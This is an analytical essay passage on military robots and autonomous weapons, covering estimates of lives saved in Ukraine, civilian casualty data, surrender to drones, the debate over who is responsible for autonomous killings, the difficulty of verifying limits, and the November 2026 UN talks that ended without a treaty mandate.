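President Zelensky has said that robots saved lives "more than 22,000 times" in three months, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*. That is the number of missions Ukraine's ground robots carried out, and most trips on foot would not have killed anyone. A better estimate of the lives saved would be

L = m × f × (a − b),

where m is the number of missions, f is the share that soldiers would otherwise have made, a is the average number of deaths per mission on foot, and b is the average number among the robot's crew. Suppose that soldiers would have made half of the 22,000 trips, with one death per 100 trips on foot and one per 1,000 with a robot. The robots then saved about 99 lives. With one death per 20 trips on foot, they saved about 540. These rates are invented, but either result would be a good reason to send the robot.

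The share f matters most for attacks. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault in which Russian drones defeated the robots. Infantry would probably have suffered badly in the same attack, but a commander might never have ordered them to make it, in which case Strawser's principle doesn't apply.

Andriy Biletskyi, a Ukrainian corps commander, has predicted that units using ground robots could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. The forecast comes from an officer whose corps is known for its robots. A 30% cut in infantry also wouldn't mean 30% fewer deaths, because the enemy targets robot and drone crews too.

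The benefit to rescuers is easier to see, although it is harder to measure in lives saved. The reactor at the German chemical plant didn't explode, so nobody knows whether the robot saved anyone.

### Enemy soldiers and civilians

Supporters of autonomous weapons also expect them to cause less suffering among the people they are used against, a claim that *Programmed to Obey* (2025) describes and then examines. Arkin's robot, which can risk waiting, might take a prisoner where a frightened soldier would shoot. So far, though, cheap drones have mostly made killing easier. By many estimates they cause most of the casualties at the front in Ukraine, and people steer nearly all of them.

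The best figures are for civilians. Short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in October 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). That was 19% of the month's civilian casualties, while long-range missiles and drones caused 55%. In September, short-range drones caused 562 casualties, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). From January to October, all weapons together killed 2,957 civilians and injured 17,218, 63% more than in the same months of 2025. These are minimum figures, and the monitors could not verify most reports from Russia and the territory it occupies.

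It would be easy to read the rise as evidence against autonomous weapons, or the fall between September and October as evidence for them. Neither reading is justified. The UN sorts casualties by type of weapon, so a drone that a pilot steers by cable until impact counts the same as one that finishes the attack by itself. The totals also depend on how many attacks each army makes:

civilian casualties = number of attacks × casualties per attack.

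If better guidance halved the casualties per attack but cheap drones tripled the number of attacks, total casualties would rise by half. The total also depends on the course of the fighting. The monitors think a temporary local ceasefire may partly explain why casualties fell in the Kherson region in October.

Operators cause some of the harm on purpose, with machines that are working correctly. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in Kherson province, and called the killings crimes against humanity. Those operators could see whom they were attacking. Software that blocked attacks on civilians might have helped, but an army that wants such attacks would not install it.

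To isolate the effect of autonomy, researchers would need to know how each drone was controlled in its last seconds, and how many drones of each kind flew near civilians without hitting any. The armies have some of this information, but the public casualty figures don't include it.

Robots can also help civilians directly. In spring 2026, a remotely driven robot picked up a 77-year-old woman who was struggling to leave the town of Lyman on foot. Its operators had attached a note that read "grandma, sit down", according to *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026).

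### Wars that are easier to start

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, raised a deeper objection in a 2002 essay, *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*. Most enemy soldiers have done nothing to deserve death, and many are conscripts. The usual justification for killing them is that soldiers on each side threaten the other, so each fights in self-defence. If one side fights from beyond the enemy's reach, its soldiers can't claim to be defending themselves. As Kahn wrote in *War Between Corporate Subjects* (Library of Social Science, 2015), "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill". The 2002 essay concludes that a force fighting without that risk has to act more like police, who may use violence only against people who are guilty of something.

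The usual reply is that a soldier can threaten people other than the one who kills him. A Russian rifleman who can't reach a robot's operator can still shoot the infantry in the next trench or occupy a village. *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* summarises the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten others' lives. That view doesn't require the person who kills them to be one of those threatened. Jeff McMahan goes further and asks who is responsible for an unjust threat, which would let defenders kill invaders from complete safety. Similarly, a police sniper behind armour keeps the right to stop a gunman. The reply seems convincing for a country defending itself, but it is weaker for a powerful state that bombs soldiers who pose no threat beyond their barracks.

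The political worry is that leaders will fight more often if their own soldiers don't die. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that American operations in Libya were not "hostilities" under the law that limits undeclared wars to 60 days, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. The low risk therefore helped the president avoid a vote in Congress. But much of the attack came from crewed aircraft and cruise missiles, so the example applies to any force used from a safe distance, with or without robots.

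Replacing soldiers with robots may not always make a government more willing to go to war, because the prospect of casualties doesn't reliably deter governments. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with soldiers and kept fighting after enormous losses. A lower threshold for using force is also sometimes good, for example if it leads a country to stop a massacre that it would otherwise have let happen.

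Replacing soldiers with robots may also shift the danger to other people. Gartzke, in *Blood and robots*, asks whether machines will make conflict "costless" in human terms or whether the logic of war will still require human sacrifice. If destroying robots doesn't hurt a country enough to make it give in, its enemy has more reason to attack the factories, the power stations and the people behind them. Any lives saved at the front would then have to be weighed against the deaths from those attacks, though robots would be only one of several causes of those deaths.

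### How a soldier surrenders to a robot

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacking a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. Killing someone who has surrendered is a war crime. The law doesn't require the enemy to be physically present, so surrendering to a machine may be possible.

*The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) describes a three-part test for surrender. The soldier must clearly show an intention to stop fighting by an action such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands. The other side must reasonably be able to notice the offer and respond to it. The soldier must then submit unconditionally.

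Robots complicate the rules on surrender. During the Iraq war, an American military lawyer told a helicopter crew that two insurgents could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. Two American military law professors take a more flexible view in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023). They compare a drone's operator to a lone infantryman who goes out to meet a group of prisoners. The operator can see raised hands, acknowledge them and lead the soldiers to a collection point, so the professors think surrender can take effect before anyone meets in person, even if the drone is unarmed.

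Ukraine built a procedure on this idea. A Russian soldier contacts a hotline, goes to an agreed place and raises both hands when the drone appears. The operator moves the drone up and down to show he has understood, then flies it slowly towards Ukrainian lines while the soldier follows. If the soldier loses sight of the drone, he waits for another.

Once a soldier surrenders, the robot's operator has to stop attacking him, and the operator's side has to protect him by telling other units not to fire and choosing a reasonably safe route for him. A commander can't refuse a surrender just because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient. If nobody can take the soldier into custody, the commander must let him go unharmed, even though he may fight again. A robot can't search a prisoner or bandage a wound, so people have to take over fairly soon.

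Ukrainian reports of surrender to ground robots have become more common:

| When | What Ukrainian sources report | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Soldiers in the Kharkiv region gave up when a robot approached their wrecked dugout | Explosive robots and drones had already hit it |
| January 2026 | Three soldiers surrendered to an armed robot near Lyman | Some outlets call it the first case, which overlooks July |
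| Winter 2026 | Four or five soldiers surrendered after a robot fired on them with a machine gun | Scouts nearby negotiated, and one Ukrainian had already died |
| Autumn 2026 | More than 250 soldiers surrendered during an offensive that used many robots | Prisoners also described running out of food |

The July case comes from Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025), and the winter one from a platoon commander's interview in 24 Канал's *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* (2026). CNN could not verify the largest surrender (Kottasová and Vlasova, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, 2026). In that operation, commanders dropped armed robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines and controlled them from Ukrainian territory. So these cases are fair evidence that soldiers will surrender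 to a machine that a person controls, but they provide no evidence about machines that act alone.

Surrendering this way is also dangerous because the soldier's own army may see it and attack. In January 2026 four Russians left a dugout, following orders from a loudspeaker on a Ukrainian drone, and a Russian drone struck them on the way. Two survived, according to ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* (2026).

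An autonomous weapon would have to recognise a surrender by itself. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) expected this to be difficult for perhaps several decades, because a robot would need to understand what people were doing as well as what they were. Software that tracks a person's joints in video has improved a lot since then, so detecting raised hands is probably no longer the hard part, but interpreting the context still is. A surprised soldier may raise his hands with a rifle hanging from his neck, and a tank crew may signal surrender by turning the gun away. Soldiers may also pretend to surrender and then open fire, as some Iraqi fighters did in 2003. Sparrow considered several remedies, including beacons that soldiers could switch on to surrender, and thought none would fully solve the problem.

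Umbrello and Wood draw the more radical conclusion that if autonomous weapons become far more capable than soldiers, soldiers facing them may already be "in the power" of the enemy. Attacking those soldiers would then be unlawful even if they hadn't surrendered. This is a very broad reading of the law, because a soldier with a working radio can still direct artillery at someone even if he has no chance against the robot.

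### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow's better-known argument, in *Killer Robots* (2007), starts from the principle that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". As an example of an unlawful killing, he imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its sensors worked and its orders were clear, but it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial.

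The programmers, though the obvious people to blame, may not be responsible when a machine attacks the wrong target. If they warned the army that this sometimes happens, the army accepted the risk. The machine may also have learned from experience after it left them. Blaming them for a choice they could neither predict nor control would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

The commander who launched the weapon seems a better candidate for blame, since armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for a machine that really chooses its own targets. As the machine makes more of the decision, the officer controls less of it, and at some point punishing the officer becomes unfair.

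The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks punishment has to make the offender suffer, and breaking or switching off a robot doesn't do that. If engineers built a robot that could suffer, its death would matter as much as a soldier's, and there would be no point in sending it in a soldier's place.

He compares these machines to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't control but can't bear full responsibility for them. Armies could decide to blame the commander, but they would sometimes punish officers for things they couldn't prevent. Heyns (2013) raised the worry in legal terms in a UN report, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, warning that states might be unable to devise an adequate system of accountability.

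Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than people often assume. He wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still like other long-range weapons that can go astray. In his argument, a gap in responsibility arises only with machines that have something like purposes of their own, which a drone that compares shapes with a picture of a tank does not have.

### Replies, and an invented incident

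Some philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the case for it rests on incoherent assumptions. One objection is that a machine too simple to be blamed looks like a tool, and people are responsible for their tools. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, proposes dividing responsibility along the chain of command, since a general who sets the rules and a captain who launches the weapon each control part of the result. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. That would answer some of Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the officer would have agreed to it. It would also make officers more careful about what they agreed to, but only if they expected real punishment.

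Command responsibility is one of three other legal routes to accountability. It makes commanders guilty if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to act. It fits robots badly because a robot can't commit a crime, so the commander has no crime to prevent. Prosecutors would more often have to charge the officer over the decision to launch the robot. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so an officer who was only careless would probably be tried by a military court at home, if at all.

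A state can be responsible for harm even if no individual is found guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a warring party responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable for compensation where appropriate. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm that its defective product causes, even if no one committed a crime.

The Vincennes case shows how these two routes work in practice. Families of the airliner's passengers sued the companies that built the ship's Aegis system, but an American appeals court rejected the suit in 1992 because the killings happened in combat. In 1996, eight years after the airliner was shot down, the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

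Suppose a major sends an autonomous drone to spend two hours searching farmland for one model of army truck. It has snowed, and the drone mistakes a farm truck for its target. The strike kills a family of five. Who is responsible depends on what investigators find.

| What investigators find | Who seems to blame | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The major had read a warning about snow | The major | Possibly a trial, and compensation from the state |
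| Testers knew about snow, but the army never told its units | The officials who didn't pass it on | Perhaps discipline, and compensation from the state |
| The maker hid its test results | The maker | Perhaps a fraud case, but relatives may be unable to sue |
| Everyone was careful and nobody knew about the fault | No individual | Compensation at most |

Only the careful case resembles Sparrow's gap, and he allowed for accidents, since his objection applies to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold someone responsible. An army might also struggle to claim that the mistake was a surprise. Nobody may have known about the snow, but everyone who works with learned components knows about distribution shift, and a commander who accepts a 5% error rate has accepted that some attacks will hit the wrong people. That makes the launch much more like firing artillery, and responsibility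 can stay with the people who approved the error rate and the location.

A more serious problem is that the family may never learn which row of the table applies to them. Even with Patriot, only later investigations showed that crews hadn't been told of known faults. If the drone destroys itself in the attack and the army keeps its test reports secret, the major can blame the software, the army can blame the maker, and the maker can point to the army's approval. Critics are therefore right to worry about accountability, but for current weapons the cause is missing evidence and weak courts more than a machine with a will of its own. Relatives usually can't bring their own claim under the law of war and have to hope their government will bring one for them.

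### When a rescue robot hurts someone

If a robot lifts a beam and breaks the leg of the man trapped under it, he can sue the fire service for negligence, and a court will ask whether its crew took reasonable care in an emergency. The crew can reply that leaving him there would have been more dangerous. Many American states also protect emergency services from suits over ordinary mistakes, so he might have to prove gross negligence.

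He could also sue the manufacturer. In many countries he would need to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect broke his leg, but not that the company was careless. European countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt rules that expressly treat software as a product, which should make claims about a faulty learned component easier to bring.

Whether the robot moved the beam by itself matters less here. If it did, the court can ask whether the fire service was reasonable to let it, just as it would ask about an operator's training. The man needs his hospital bill paid, so nobody has to decide whether the robot deserves punishment. He also has advantages that the farm family lacks: the people who hurt him owed him a duty of care, a local court will hear the case, and an insurer may well settle it. His lawyer would still want the robot's log, because its camera recording and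 list of commands could show whether the operator, the software or the falling building broke his leg.

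## Whether limits can be defined, checked and agreed

Courts act only after a robot has hurt someone. A limit meant to prevent the harm must specify which weapons it covers, and governments will want a way to check that their rivals obey it. More than ten years of talks have produced a rough definition of autonomous weapons, but no method of checking compliance and no binding rules.

### Autonomy as a function

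An inspector can recognise a tank or a landmine by looking at it, but can't see autonomy in the same way because it concerns what a weapon does after someone activates it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can apparently carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve or abort each attack. The drone's settings and the army's procedures therefore make it semi-autonomous in practice.

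A definition can be based on what a weapon is able to do or on what its army permits it to do. A treaty covering every weapon that can attack without approval would include the Altius, even when operators approve each strike. If a treaty covered only weapons authorised to act alone, an army could avoid it by ordering operators to approve each strike, and could quickly reverse that order. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is closer to a definition based on ability, since a drone with even one autonomous mode is subject to its senior reviews. Just Security calls a weapon fully autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to select and attack targets alone.

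It is also unclear which parts of a system count as the weapon. Suppose a command program takes in pictures from 50 drones, picks out a truck and sends the nearest armed drone to the truck's coordinates. The drone attacks only the target it received, but no person chose that target. CSIS would count the program itself as an autonomous weapon. Its proposed definition covers "any agent" able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one. CSIS argues that this follows from the directive's own test, which concerns the operator's role and not what the weapon is made of. CSIS also wants the United States to build such software quickly, so it isn't trying to slow development.

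The proposal would close a loophole, but CSIS also describes its scope more loosely, as any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that only ranks targets for an officer, or perhaps one that decides which units get ammunition. If all such programs needed two rounds of senior review, the reviewers would have little time for the dangerous ones.

An article in Just Security proposes keeping the Pentagon's categories and explaining how they apply. For example, a commander might send a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier, only for the tanks to scatter before the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, or whether the commander's choice of target has lapsed. The article also recommends that the Pentagon state where AI programs that plan operations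 fit in these categories.

The narrower update looks easier to agree on, and a treaty would need the update's worked examples whichever definition it used. But the update should cover the command program at least when the program's choice of target leads to an attack that no person has approved. The December 2025 draft arguably does this already, since it describes a combination of weapons and technology.

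### Why a software change is hard to detect

In the simplest design, human approval is one condition in the drone's program, which lets it fire only if the operator has pressed a button. If the drone already recognises targets to suggest them, a programmer can remove that condition without changing anything else. The drone will look the same in its hangar and satellite pictures. Arms inspectors can rely on missile counts partly because an army needs a factory and months of work to build more, but the same army could change the software on a thousand drones overnight.

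Inspectors could in principle check the software itself. A standard calculation turns any program into a short string of characters called a hash, which almost certainly changes if anyone alters the program. An army could deposit the hash of its approved software, and inspectors could compare it with the hashes of drones they picked at random, without reading the code. If the army had altered a share f of its drones, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n would be

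1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With 5% of the drones altered, inspectors would need to check 59 for a 95% chance of finding one.

That result would hold only for the day of the inspection, and only for drones the army had declared. An altered drone might also report the old hash, unless its hardware prevented this. Someone would still have to check that the approved version waits for an operator. Armies would probably refuse such inspections, because an enemy that understood the software could learn how to fool it.

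Without inspections, governments would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as attack logs. A log can record which target the software proposed, what the operator saw and when they approved the attack. Hundreds of approvals a second apart would be good evidence that nobody was properly checking the targets. But the army keeps the log, and a drone that explodes on impact destroys its own copy. Depositing records with an outside body every day would make them hard to rewrite later, though an army could still leave out missions it wanted to hide.

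Test records show which faults an army knew about, but they apply only to the software version and conditions that engineers tested. If the records included the software's hash, investigators could at least tell whether a wrecked weapon was running the version that had passed.

Legal reviews have a similar weakness. Each state reviews its own weapons and seldom publishes the result, and governments disagree about when an update requires another review. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, France and the United States list the review of modified weapons as unresolved. The United States suggested that countries voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law. This could help careful armies improve their reviews but wouldn't expose an army that was dishonest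 about its own.

Limits on physical features are easier to check. Inspectors can measure a warhead, count the munitions on a vehicle or test how long a battery lasts. A drone with 20 minutes of power can search an area for no longer than that. A ban on guns on small ground robots would be even easier to check, but it would also ban the armed robots that Ukraine drives remotely. If weapons had to carry a radio receiver, inspectors could confirm only that someone could have supervised them. Limits on physical features can reduce the damage an autonomous weapon does, but inspectors can't use them to tell whether a weapon is autonomous.

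None of these methods would reliably reveal a rival's hidden autonomous mode in peacetime, and governments that fear an attack have good reason to take this seriously. But it is a weaker argument against having any rules at all, because the law of war already contains many rules that no inspector enforces.

### Landmines and blinding lasers

Supporters of a treaty often point to the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, neither of which relies on routine inspections. Members of the mine treaty report their stockpiles every year and must destroy them within four years of joining. Campaigners and mine-clearance teams do much of the checking.

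The mine ban also shows that a treaty can regulate how a weapon functions. A Claymore mine, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is lawful under the treaty if a soldier sets it off by remote control, but not if a tripwire does. This is close to the difference between a drone that waits for approval to strike and one that doesn't. But violations of the mine ban are easier to prove, because mines stay in the ground for years and a deminer can find the tripwire. Similarly, a doctor can recognise a retina burned by a laser. Drone strikes seldom leave such clear evidence, as the case of Russia's V2U showed.

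Blinding lasers also had less military value than autonomous weapons do. The 1995 laser protocol bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their laser rangefinders and laser-guided bombs. The United States, Russia and China all joined and gave up little. Autonomous weapons help armies cope with jamming and a shortage of drone crews, which makes them much harder to give up. The laser ban is a better precedent for prohibiting only autonomous weapons that target people, if governments act before armies depend on them.

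### From expert meetings to a draft

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in informal expert meetings in 2014. Their 2016 review conference set up the present expert group, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), and in 2019 members adopted 11 guiding principles. In 2023 they asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met formally on this for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. The members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

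The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block it. On November 6, 2025, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots regrets that the resolution asked for so little. The resolution called on CCW members to finish the draft elements "with a view to future negotiation", but did not start negotiations or order more consultations in New York.

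A government could therefore vote for the resolution without wanting a treaty, so readiness to negotiate is a better measure of support for one. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties.

The expert group adopted its weakened final report on September 4, 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group's Dutch chair called it "a monumental result", while Austria complained that a few delegations forced through fundamental changes at the last minute. Both had a point, because states as far apart as Russia and Austria had agreed on what the weapons are, but Brazil objects in the United Nations transcript that the report no longer recognises the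 existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the Review Conference in Geneva proposing to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states backed a one-year deadline instead.

The conference opened on Monday, November 16, with a dispute about who could speak. Just before the meeting, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to statements by observers such as the European Union. In September, Russia had complained of "accusatory, politicized statements" by observers and argued that the rules gave them no automatic right to speak (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, 2026). In November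 it blocked the agenda, and delegates continued in informal, closed talks without the observers, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Midway through the week, a campaign count listed 98 states as backing binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' headline was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. The group was about three-quarters the size of the CCW's membership, but its size made no difference because the CCW decides by consensus.

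Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and followed the changes to the proposal as delegates tried to win over Russia and the United States.

| When | Wording under discussion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty would be the goal |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" | Both the task and its result were in dispute |
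| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No promise of a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal status left open |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No mention of negotiations or prohibitions |

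Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates heard that Moscow had not instructed its team to accept any negotiations. Jurist reports that Russia still considered existing law sufficient and cited an earlier paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. In September its delegation had argued that the experts needed several years, and perhaps specialised subgroups, because the legal and technical questions were detailed and the technology was changing quickly. This is a fair description of the work, but it doesn't explain why the guidelines should be voluntary.

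According to Stanciuc, EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, as Russia and the United States did. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urging compromise: "We cannot leave the table with empty hands". Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

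The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The parties will then decide, again by consensus. The earlier concessions probably mattered more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which attracted the most attention. By two o'clock, treaty supporters had given up any promise that the result would be binding. Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may prove more damaging, because the experts could now fulfil their mandate with a text that only explains existing law.

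### Two readings of the result

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, defended it as a significant step forward given that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

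The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, accused governments of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one because the group now has to write an instrument, not just a list of possible elements. But Russia or the United States can still block the text, or could later block making it binding. The November decision gives neither government a new reason to agree, so the campaigners' reading seems more accurate.

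### A treaty without the main military powers

Treaty supporters could also use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, with all states free to attend. A majority is 65 parties, and 66 have already said they are ready to negotiate. However, some might hesitate to confront the United States and Russia in writing. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt protocols in the same way as the convention itself. States adopted the convention by consensus, so opponents would probably claim a veto at the conference too.

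The other option is to negotiate outside the CCW, as governments have done before. After CCW talks in 1996 produced only partial limits on mines, Canada invited willing countries to write a ban, and they finished it the next year. Norway led a similar effort that produced the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots argues that willing states should go ahead even if others stay out. Their treaty could include the ban on targeting people that the CCW draft lacks, cover police forces as well as armies, and require members to keep logs and report on their weapon reviews. Members could also stop their companies from selling parts for prohibited weapons.

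The treaty wouldn't bind the countries most likely to use the weapons. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the mine ban. Singapore's delegate argued in September that a treaty without the states that have significant capabilities would "hardly be considered effective". A widely supported ban can still influence countries that don't join, but not reliably. In 2014 the United States promised to follow most of the mine treaty's rules outside the Korean peninsula, but in 2024 it agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines.

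Treaty members would also need rules for fighting beside allies that use autonomous weapons. The cluster munitions treaty allows joint operations with countries outside it, and NATO countries would probably want the same permission here. Countries close to Russia might not join at all, since several have already left the mine ban treaty.

A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would therefore have little effect on the fighting in Ukraine. It could do more to keep autonomous weapons away from police forces, and from armies that don't expect to fight a major power. Willing states could start drafting it while the CCW group continues its work, although India and South Korea have warned against creating competing sets of rules.
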